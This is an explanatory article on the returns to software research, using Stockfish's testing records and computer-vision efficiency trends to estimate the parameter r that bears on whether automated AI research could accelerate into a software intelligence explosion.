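# Chess engines and computer vision as evidence on the returns to software research

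## The question of returns: Yudkowsky's 2013 chess argument and the parameter r

Returns to research effort are the gain in a technology that a given increase in research produces. Economists have estimated them for crop yields, medicines and computer chips. For software, they bear on whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) would speed up or slow down if AI software did the research that improves it. Two effects work against each other. An improved program needs less computation, so the same computers can run more artificial researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the one before. If the first effect is larger, progress accelerates even without more computers, which writers on the subject call a software intelligence explosion. If the second is larger, progress continues but each step takes longer.

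The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines. Nobody has yet observed this loop of self-improvement run from end to end on a fixed amount of hardware, so attempts to estimate its strength rely on fields where people have improved software for years and kept records. Computer chess is one of the oldest. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the first published program that could play a full game to 1951. Computer vision, the recognition of objects in images, has a shorter record but is closer to modern AI.

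### Chess as evidence in 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, brought chess programs into the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper recast Good's claim as a question about returns, or how much a system gets back when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky borrowed the number k from nuclear engineering, where it counts the neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. He called the AI counterpart of k below one the "intelligence fizzle". The argument for a fizzle is that most interesting problems involve searching through exponentially many possibilities. Each equal step in performance would then require several times the computing power of the last, and a machine that reinvests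 its gains would soon get almost nothing for them.

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, and each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions. Yudkowsky noted that if the program stays the same, exponentially more computing power yields only a linear gain in depth, and apparently a linear gain in Elo. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other. A 100-point lead predicts an average score of about 64 percent for the stronger player, whether the players are beginners or champions.

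Yudkowsky also compared two chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second and had a rating of around 2,700. Deep Rybka 3, a later program on a four-core Intel processor, ran at 2.4 billion and had a rating of 3,202. The newer program was some 500 points stronger, a lead at which the Elo formula predicts a score of about 95 percent. Its hardware was only a fifth as fast, so the gain came from algorithms.

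The comparison is rough. Elsewhere in the paper Yudkowsky puts Rybka's machine at 2.8 billion operations, which changes little. The ratings are a bigger problem, because Elo differences are meaningful only among players who share a pool of opponents. The figure of 3,202 comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware, while Deep Blue became famous for beating a human champion.

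Yudkowsky inferred from cases like this that, wherever computing performance visibly improves, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. He thought this was definitely true of chess, and added that chess enthusiasts put far less effort into their programs than Intel puts into its chips. The point about effort is arguably the more important one, since a return is the gain divided by the effort behind it, but he gave no count of people or hours.

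Katja Grace, a visiting researcher at MIRI, measured the gain the same year, using data on six fields, among them chess and Go programs, factoring, physics simulation and some forms of machine learning. According to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, the work was meant to shed light on intelligence explosion microeconomics. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. The data were often noisy, but improvement mostly came in small increments and was fairly smooth over the years. These gains are smaller than Yudkowsky's rule implies. If algorithms contribute at most as much as hardware, a new program on an old computer should at best match an old program on a new computer.

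Later evidence on chess favours Yudkowsky. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested the 2013 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, against the 2021 version. The old engine needed about 32 times the computing power to match the new one, but processors of similar price had become only eight times faster. This eightfold speed-up closed between 30 and 50 percent of the Elo gap, depending on whether the gap was measured from games between Stockfish versions or from a rating list covering many engines. Ho and colleagues (2024) say in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that algorithmic advances have mattered about as much as hardware across a wider range of fields, including game playing.

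Elo can rise linearly while software efficiency grows exponentially, so much of the apparent conflict between linear Elo and rapid algorithmic progress is a matter of units. Software efficiency here means how much less computation a newer program needs to match an older one's performance. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points, a plausible figure for engines at ordinary settings. Rybka's lead is then worth about seven doublings, and its smaller machine accounts for two more, which together imply that software efficiency had risen several hundredfold.

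The conclusion can depend on the unit used to measure progress. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to argue against Good. If designing machines has the diminishing returns of chess, so that the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows like T log T, only slightly faster than linearly. The post acknowledged that nobody can know whether machine design is like this, but called the idea very plausible. Its calculation treats intelligence as something like an Elo rating, whereas an automated laboratory gains researchers through efficiency. Halving the computation each one needs lets twice as many run on the same machines, even if the saving adds few rating points. Whether the extra researchers can keep up with harder problems is a separate question that requires data on effort.

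Yudkowsky listed chess with Moore's law, scientific publishing, the evolution of the human brain and other examples. Their returns follow quite different curves, and he concluded that no single law covers them all. He based his expectation of an explosion mainly on human evolution rather than chess, since he saw no sign that later evolutionary improvements had taken longer than earlier ones. He wanted a causal model of how chess programs improve as a function of computing resources and the cumulative time that engineers spend on the algorithms. A plot of ratings against calendar years is not enough to forecast what faster engineers would do, because the trend holds only while the engineers stay the same.

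Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own supported only vague qualitative predictions. The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent, preferred to extrapolate well-measured trends and distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky moved towards Hanson's view on one point. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because programmers shared their improvements, and this made Yudkowsky take more seriously a future in which many AI projects advance together and none pulls far ahead.

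### The Jones law and the definition of r

Growth economics already had an equation of the kind Yudkowsky was asking for. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to chess engines and other software. The Jones law of motion is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency. If a new version of an engine plays as well as the old one on half the computation, A has doubled. The term dA/dt is the change in A per unit of time, so the whole left side is a proportional growth rate, such as 30 percent a year. I is research effort, measured by whatever the records provide, such as tests run, authors publishing or hours worked. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace of growth.

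The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding effort at a given moment speeds up progress. Doubling the growth rate takes twice the effort if λ is 1 and four times the effort if λ is 0.5. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Yudkowsky's paper gives an example from chess. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, of whom about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far above the level of its best individual members but lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human thinking adds up poorly across people, but weakened the claim when he learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum.

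The exponent β (beta) governs how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0, they do not get harder. If it is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain.

The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. Suppose that efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, at rates g_A and g_I. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which requires β g_A = λ g_I, or g_A/g_I = λ/β = r. Software efficiency therefore doubles r times for each doubling of research effort.

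This also gives a reason to measure chess progress by efficiency rather than Elo. Erdil and colleagues say the law suits a measure that eventually grows exponentially when effort does, and they would use this test to choose between a quantity, its logarithm and its exponential. Choosing a measure of effort is harder. For chess, one could count the people who work on the leading engines, or all researchers worldwide who work on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrower count often grows far faster because it starts from a lower base, and the same record of improvement then gives a lower r.

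### Why the threshold is one

Suppose now that AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. The number of artificial researchers that the computers can run rises in proportion to efficiency, so I = cA, where c stands for the computing stock. The law becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If β exceeds λ, r is below one and the doublings lengthen. If the exponents are equal, r is exactly one and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If λ exceeds β, r is above one and each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Physical limits would stop a real program from becoming infinitely efficient, but the equation doesn't include them.

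The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply its pace changes. If r is 0.8 and λ is 1, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, β is 0.625 and the increase is 9 percent. A value a little below one, such as the 0.83 that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives for Stockfish, therefore implies a gentle slowdown rather than a sudden halt.

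Yudkowsky's paper includes a special case of this calculation, for chips instead of software. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and the researchers then run on the computers themselves, the first doubling still takes 18 months, but the second takes 9 and the third 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after a total of 36 months. In the terms of the Jones law, λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning the researchers speed up and the problems get no harder. Yudkowsky did not believe this as a quantitative forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had once suggested to him, offhand, that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers got better, which amounts to r = 1 and continues the old trend. They disagreed about β, which neither had measured.

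Setting I equal to cA requires two assumptions. The first is that A measures efficiency in running a finished system, not in training it, because runtime efficiency determines how many copies the hardware can run. The second is that thinking is the only input to research. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does not greatly reduce the computation those experiments need.

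### A toy model of papers and doublings

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, works through the same dynamics without calculus. It starts with one AI system that runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such systems, then four after the next doubling, and so on. Each system always writes one paper a month, so only the number of papers needed for the next doubling varies.

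| Doubling | Systems at work | Papers triple each time | Months | Papers double each time | Months | Papers rise by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. Doublings speed up only if the number of papers needed for each one grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time. If the number of papers triples each time, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If it rises by half, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months. Output is proportional to the number of systems, so λ is 1 in all three cases, and r is about 0.63 when the number of papers triples and 1.71 when it rises by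 half.

Forethought defines r slightly differently from Epoch AI, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Epoch's ratio λ/β refers to effort at a given moment. The two definitions agree when effort grows exponentially, because the running total of an exponentially growing quantity eventually doubles as often as the quantity itself. They also agree on the threshold, because an automated workforce grows exponentially at r = 1, so both definitions give a value of one.

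Epoch's and Forethought's definitions of r can give different values when research effort is constant. If λ and β are both 0.5, Epoch's r is 1. Suppose a research team stays the same size for decades. Its cumulative effort doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles. Under the Jones law with these values, efficiency grows with the square of time, so it doubles twice over the same interval, and Forethought's r is 2.

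## The chess estimate from Stockfish's testing records

Estimating r requires a record in which efficiency and effort both vary over many dates. Few software projects keep such a record, but Stockfish does. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, plays the changed engine against the current one over many games. The developers adopt the change if it scores well enough. The results are public, and Erdil and colleagues used those from 2013 onwards to measure both sides of the Jones law.

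### From Elo points to efficiency

The efficiency estimate comes from Stockfish's regression tests, in which the developers match newer versions of the engine against older ones. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a series from August 2020 with 40,000 games per test. In the single-processor games, each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. These matches measure gains in Elo points. Converting those gains into equivalent computation requires knowing how many points a faster computer would add.

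Stockfish's developers had measured that too. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), which reproduces their figures, gives 1.43 Elo points for each 1 percent of extra speed in games of this length, and 2.10 points in much shorter games. Erdil and colleagues use the first figure and compound it. A gain of ΔE points then counts as an efficiency gain by a factor of

exp(ΔE / 142.987)

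so that about 99 points equal a doubling of speed. For example, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, puts the improvement from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 at roughly 130 points. By this formula, Stockfish 12 could match its predecessor on about 40 percent of the computation.

The conversion gave 255 data points on efficiency. For effort, Erdil and colleagues counted the tests that Fishtest completed each day.

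### Fitting a record with a jump in it

The Jones law describes smooth progress, but real progress depends partly on luck, so the fitted model adds a random element. Such elements usually follow a bell curve, under which very large surprises practically never happen. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions quickly on an ordinary processor. Until then, Stockfish had relied on handwritten rules for this. A bell-curve model could fit this jump only by distorting the exponents, so Erdil and colleagues chose a family of distributions with a long upper tail, which allows occasional jumps in efficiency. Even in simulations of the fitted model, jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon.

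They then found the exponents that make the actual record most probable, and refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets, alongside those from their similar analysis of US economic productivity.

| | Stockfish | US productivity |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 (0.066) | 5.42 (2.51) |
| λ | 0.392 (0.079) | 1.33 (0.82) |
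| r | 0.825 (0.15) | 0.251 (0.056), assuming λ is above zero |
| p-value for the hypothesis that effort has no effect | 0.004 | 0.13 |

With a λ of 0.392, doubling the number of tests per day raises the pace of improvement by only 31 percent, and doubling the pace takes nearly six times as many tests. With a β of 0.476, each doubling of efficiency reduces the pace of improvement from a given amount of testing by 28 percent. If research effort grew in proportion to efficiency, as in the simple model of automated research, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6 percent longer than the last.

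The estimate of r lies about 1.2 standard errors below one. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that r is above one, before accounting for doubts about the data or the model. Erdil and colleagues note that seemingly small modeling choices about the random element, such as whether all the effort spent at one moment is subject to the same random shock, substantially change the estimates of λ, β and r.

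### Does effort matter at all?

A ratio of exponents means little if the chosen measure of effort is unrelated to progress. Erdil and colleagues therefore compared their model with one in which λ is zero, so Stockfish improves at the same pace however many tests Fishtest runs. The p-value was about 0.004, which means that if effort had no effect, the fuller model would show an advantage at least this large about four times in a thousand.

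They also fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the data points and used them to predict the rest. The model with effort did better by 2.79 nats, which means it gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the other model did. They call this a slight advantage. They chose the 80 percent cut so that the jump of 2020 fell in the first part. With an earlier cut, neither fitted model would have accounted for jumps, and the result would have depended on which one happened to allow for larger deviations from its predictions.

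The US figures on productivity and research effort, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compiled for 1948 to 2014, fail the same test. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and effort by 5.15 percent, both so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. That is too high for the data to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. The 67 annual observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would, by Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb. In 6 of the 100 resampled fits, λ was negative, which would mean that research slows progress. Testing on Fishtest tracked Stockfish's efficiency much less closely, which makes the two effects easier to separate.

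If r for the whole economy is about 0.25, research on chess software has had more than three times the returns of research in general. But accepting the economy-wide figure requires separate reasons to believe that the number of researchers drives productivity.

### Why the growth-rate ratio gives 2.4

A much quicker way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which gives an estimate of about 2.4. That is almost three times the fitted value and well above the threshold of one.

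The discrepancy follows from the Jones law. Solving it between a starting date and a later date t gives

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

The right-hand side sums effort, raised to the power λ, over the whole period. If Fishtest ran the same number of tests every day for ten years, the sum and efficiency would still rise, but effort would not grow, so the growth-rate ratio would be infinite whatever the true r. Using the ratio means attributing to growth in effort the progress that constant effort would have produced.

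The two methods agree once efficiency and effort are growing exponentially at steady rates, but Stockfish was far from that state. With an r of 0.825 and testing that grows by 23 percent a year, efficiency should eventually grow by about 19 percent a year. Stockfish's efficiency was growing almost three times as fast, as one would expect of a project that still had many easier improvements left for the amount of testing it did. The fitted exponents imply that, at the average rates, this growth slows by only about a sixth in a year.

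Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio also works when effort rises continuously and λ is large, in which case the latest and largest efforts dominate the sum. At a λ of 0.392, however, a year of testing from a decade earlier still contributes about 40 percent as much as the current year, so the estimate has to account for earlier testing.

Later progress looks slower, as the law predicts. Stockfish's announcement of version 17.1 reports a gain of up to 20 Elo points over version 17, released about seven months earlier. By the same conversion, this is an efficiency gain of about 15 percent, or 27 percent a year. However, this is only one release, and Elo gains may also shrink because engines at this level draw so many games.

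### What a count of tests measures

Each Fishtest test starts with a programmer's idea, but most of its cost is computing, so the number of tests doesn't measure researchers or hours of work. According to Stockfish's notes on version 16, Fishtest can now use tens of thousands of processor cores. The λ of 0.392 therefore describes the effect of increasing ideas and the computing power to check them together. It does not measure how much faster Stockfish would improve with twice as many programmers and the same machines.

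This distinction is easy to miss. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its return to research effort partly on Stockfish because the data there are by far the best. But it describes the value of about 0.4 as a return to human labour.

The number of tests is also an inexact measure of computing power. Fishtest looks for very small improvements. In its longer games, a change that makes the engine 1 percent faster has nearly an 85 percent chance of passing. Detecting a gain half that size with the same confidence takes about four times as many games. If typical improvements have shrunk as the engine has matured, the computation per test has probably grown, and the count understates the growth in effort. Correcting for that would tend to lower r. The games also run on a clock, so making Stockfish more efficient does not reduce the computation its tests need, whereas the simple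 model of automated research assumes that efficiency gains directly increase research effort.

The count also leaves out work done elsewhere, including the work behind NNUE, the largest single gain in the record. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) credits NNUE to Yu Nasu, who published the method in 2018 for programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In late 2017, AlphaZero, a neural-network program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, had already beaten Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. According to Stockfish's notes on version 17, data from Leela Chess Zero, a separate open-source engine, is essential for training Stockfish's networks. The daily count includes none of the research or computing behind these projects except where Stockfish's developers tested the results.

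The estimate of r depends more on how fast this missing effort grew than on how large it was. If outside work grew at the same rate as Fishtest's testing, leaving it out would change the estimate little. The true r is lower than 0.83 if outside work grew faster, and higher if it grew more slowly. Faster growth seems more likely, at least around 2020, because neural networks for playing games went from a novelty to a standard part of Stockfish in about three years.

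Progress may also affect effort. When the engine is improving quickly and further gains look likely, programmers may submit more ideas and volunteers may lend more machines, which would make the fit overstate λ. If people instead worked harder when progress stalled, the fit would understate it. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none that they trusted, so they made no correction. They accept that the problem could overturn their finding that testing affects progress at all.

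### Old and new engines on equal hardware

Matches between engines provide a way to check the efficiency series without using the formula. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked for such matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing set. He wanted to separate improvements in software from mere adaptation to bigger computers, because only the former show what a huge increase in software research might achieve.

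Christiano proposed two matches. In one, the new engine gets less and less computation until it plays as well as the old engine did on the hardware of its day. In the other, the old engine gets more and more computation until it plays as well as the new one does on modern hardware. If newer programs had mostly adapted to bigger machines, the old engine's computation would have to be increased by a far larger factor in the second match than the new engine's could be cut in the first.

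*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* came close to running this pair of tests on the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The old version needed a 32-fold boost to match the new one. In the handicap test, the new version played level with the old when it examined 375,000 positions a move against the old version's 10 million, a factor of about 27. The two factors are similar, so adaptation seems to have contributed little over those eight years, although the second factor rests on only ten games.

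A comparison over a longer period gives an efficiency gain that depends on the level of play. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, played level with the 2021 Stockfish when Rebel examined 800 times as many positions. When both examined 17.5 million positions a move, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 points behind. Rating lists suggest that Rebel gained only 274 points from about 200 times the computation of a 1994 computer, or 36 for each doubling. At that rate, it would need tens of millions of times more computation to catch up, so no single number for A can describe the gain at both levels of play. The series that Erdil and colleagues use is less affected by this problem, because it follows one engine in small steps over about a decade.

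The matches also test the conversion from Elo to efficiency. Stockfish's own tests put the 2013 and 2021 versions 631 points apart, which the formula converts to an 82-fold gain in efficiency, but the direct match gave a 32-fold gain. A rating list in which many different engines play each other puts them only 379 points apart, which would imply a 14-fold gain. Games between versions of the same engine evidently exaggerate the gap, and the formula seems to remove only part of the exaggeration.

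The value of r depends heavily on this conversion. Measuring progress in doublings rather than Elo points changes β but not λ. If a doubling is worth fewer points, the same record contains more doublings, so each one adds less to the difficulty of further progress, and r rises in proportion.

| Elo points per doubling of speed | Basis | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 32-fold gain over 631 points in direct matches | 0.65 |
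| 99 | Conversion used by Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 |
| 82 | Value at which r reaches the threshold | 1.00 |
| 70 | Rule of thumb for engines at ordinary settings | 1.17 |

Neither 126 nor 70 is a proper replacement for 99. The direct matches used faster games than the regression tests, and the rule of thumb gives a single number for a gain that varies widely. In the discussion under Christiano's post, the person who ran the matches put the gain from a doubling at 300 points when an engine has very little computation and at 30 after about ten doublings. The developers' own figure at least comes from games of the right length, but they recommend it only for speed-ups below about 5 percent, and the series applies it over several hundred points. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include any of this uncertainty, and plausible conversions fall on both sides of the threshold.

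### Later use and Epoch AI's reading

More papers have cited the chess estimate than have offered a competing one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, repeats the figure and calls the work by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed study to date of returns to software research. Newer estimates concern AI itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models but does not revisit Stockfish. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on those newer figures and does not use chess in its argument.

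Epoch AI considers an r of 0.83 weak evidence against runaway progress if AI research resembles work on chess engines. It gives this estimate more weight than those for four other kinds of software, whose central values all exceed one, because Stockfish has by far the most detailed records.

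## The computer vision estimate from efficiency trends and author counts

Computer vision is the closest to modern AI of the four other kinds of software. Its estimate of r is about 1.4, but it rests on much less evidence than the chess estimate. It uses one average growth rate for a whole decade, while the chess estimate uses 255 measurements of efficiency.

### Efficiency in image recognition

Researchers in this field usually measure training efficiency, or how much less computation a newer method needs to train a model to the same accuracy. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured it in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. By 2019, training a model to that accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012, so the computation required had halved every 16 months.

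Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the halving time depends on the accuracy one chooses. They calculated 7.7 months for models that identify 60 percent of images correctly, but less than a month for 88 percent. Early methods might never reach 88 percent, however much computation they had, so almost any later method that does reach it looks like a gain in efficiency.

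They avoided choosing a single standard by fitting one equation to 124 models that researchers had tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took at most three models from any paper and left out later re-implementations, whose reported results they considered unreliable. Apart from random error, the equation is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

P is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. C stands for effective computation and D for effective data, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns each into a number between 0 and 1. A model therefore scores well only if it has enough of both. Effective computation depends on the year of publication as well as on the amount of computing:

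C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(computation)

D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of computation. The ratio of α_year to α_compute determines how much extra computation a year of better methods is equivalent to. The best-fitting values are 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of better methods is equivalent to almost tripling computation. Averaged over resampled versions of the data, the doubling time for effective computation from better methods is 8.95 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

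This figure describes image recognition from 2012 to 2022, not the current rate of progress in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate, so the figure isn't evidence that progress was steady. They had too few models to estimate how the rate changed, and most of those models were from the later years.

The equation also assumes that everyone publishing in the same year has equally good methods. Anson Ho made this assumption in a study of language models and discusses the problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The economist Parker Whitfill had pointed out that some laboratories have better methods than others, which could bias the result in either direction. Progress in language models might be up to nine times slower than Ho had estimated. The vision equation does not correct for this kind of bias.

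### Counting the authors

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort using OpenAlex, a database that tags research papers by subject. They counted the people who had published papers tagged with both computer vision and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

Efficiency that doubles every nine months grows at ln 2 / 0.75, or 0.92 a year in log terms. The paper's growth-rate ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew at 0.92 / 1.45, or 0.64 a year. Over ten years, efficiency would double about 13.3 times, a gain of roughly 10,000-fold, while the number of authors would double 9.2 times, or about 580-fold.

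Deep learning was still a small part of computer vision in 2012, which helps explain why the author count rose so steeply. If a broader count, perhaps of everyone working on computer vision, had grown half as fast, at 0.32 a year, the ratio would double to 2.9. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and say they had too little data to choose between measures on better grounds.

Other corrections would lower the ratio. The author count leaves out the computers used for experiments, whereas the count of Stockfish tests includes them indirectly. If a combined measure of people and machines had grown at 0.92 a year, the ratio would be one. Changes in the average ability of researchers could raise or lower the ratio.

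The ratio depends just as much on the efficiency figure. The ratio falls to 0.82 with the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found. The ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's 95 percent range give 0.51 and 3.7.

### A Bayesian update on one observation

In addition to calculating the ratio, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and gives more weight to the values that make the observed data more likely. The four unknowns in their version of the Jones law are λ, β, the overall pace of progress, and the size of random fluctuations. The priors for λ and β are very broad, each with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.08 to 12.7, so the prior for r has a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.027 to 37.5.

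The update weights each combination of values by how likely it is to produce the observed gain in efficiency, given the growth in authors. Under steady growth, an r of 0.1 would turn 9.2 doublings of effort into less than one doubling of efficiency, and an r of 10 would turn them into 92. The observed gain was 13.3 doublings, so such values lose most of their weight. The 90 percent range for r narrows to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. Between 75 and 95 percent of the probability lies above the threshold of one.

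The separate exponents are much less certain, because many pairs with a similar ratio explain one growth rate equally well. The 90 percent range is 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for β.

Nobody can test whether the model fits computer vision, because there is only one observation. With Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could check whether including the number of tests improved the predictions for later years. In vision, a model in which authors have no effect can match the single observation perfectly by assuming the right constant rate of progress. Splitting the vision trend into yearly figures would not help, since Erdil and Besiroglu had already assumed the same proportional gain every year.

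The estimate therefore relies on the prior for what the data cannot determine. Erdil and colleagues set the prior for the overall pace so that efficiency and effort typically grow exponentially together, a pattern they had seen in many fields. When both grow exponentially, r equals the ratio of their growth rates, and the median estimate of r, 1.44, is almost identical to that ratio, 1.45. In chess, the same assumption would have given an r of about 2.4 instead of 0.83.

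The error is probably smaller in vision, because the number of authors grew so fast that recent effort outweighs the early years. Suppose efficiency grew twice as fast at the start of the decade as on average, while the number of authors rose steadily. The Jones law then gives an r of about 1.3 if λ is 1, and about 1.05 if λ is 0.4, close to the Stockfish value. An early burst of easy progress could therefore remove most of the margin by which r exceeds one.

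The published range also understates the uncertainty about efficiency. The update treats the nine-month doubling time as exact, although the original study could not rule out two years.

### Three sister estimates

Erdil and colleagues applied the same method to three other fields: reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, for example on video games; SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true at once; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints.

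| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the efficiency figure behind it is the least direct. Erdil and colleagues derived that figure by combining the source study's finding that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The high r also reflects slow growth in effort, since the growth-rate ratio of 4.17 implies that the number of authors grew by only about 8 percent a year.

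According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study behind the reinforcement learning figure found doubling times of 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the standard of performance. Assuming the same growth in authors, these doubling times would give growth-rate ratios from 3.7 down to 1.0.

The choice of problem makes a similar difference in linear programming. Over two decades, algorithms became about nine times faster on ordinary problems and about 50 times faster on problems that require some whole-number answers. Using the 50-fold speedup would raise the growth-rate ratio from 1.5 to about 2.7.

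### Training models and running them

Even a well-measured r above one would mean less in vision than in chess. The feedback model depends on runtime efficiency, which the Stockfish series measures. The vision series measures the computation needed to train a model, and halving that does not by itself let the same computers run twice as many copies. The reinforcement learning series is even further from runtime efficiency, because it measures how much practice a program needs. Epoch AI therefore warns that r = 1 is not always an important threshold in these fields.

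Training and runtime efficiency may still improve at similar rates. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to run image recognition models of equal performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. This is close to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for training. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares a halving time of eight months for training with about seven and a half months derived from falling prices. But similar rates do not guarantee an r above one. If runtime efficiency in vision doubled every 15 months and effort grew at 0.64 a year, the growth-rate ratio would be 0.87.

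Eth and Davidson also reply that a laboratory that can train more cheaply can spend the savings on a larger model with new abilities, which they consider more valuable than existing abilities at a lower cost. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to the output of AI researchers as running twice as many copies would.

This makes training efficiency relevant, but it doesn't settle how much research a doubling of training efficiency makes possible. A larger model usually takes more compute to run, so the same hardware supports fewer copies, and each copy has to be good enough to make up for the smaller number. Davidson has called the vision analysis the best-quality data on this question, but accepts that converting gains in ability into runtime efficiency requires speculative assumptions.

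### Larger budgets and better data

In the vision equation, the time trend includes any improvement that the amounts of computation and data do not explain. Recent work on language models suggests that this improvement may come from larger training budgets and better data as well as from new ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed without them. Together, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several scales. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy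 level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more computation.

Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain from these changes could be 3,360-fold. The move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data made up 88 percent of that gain in log terms, and both are worth more at larger scales.

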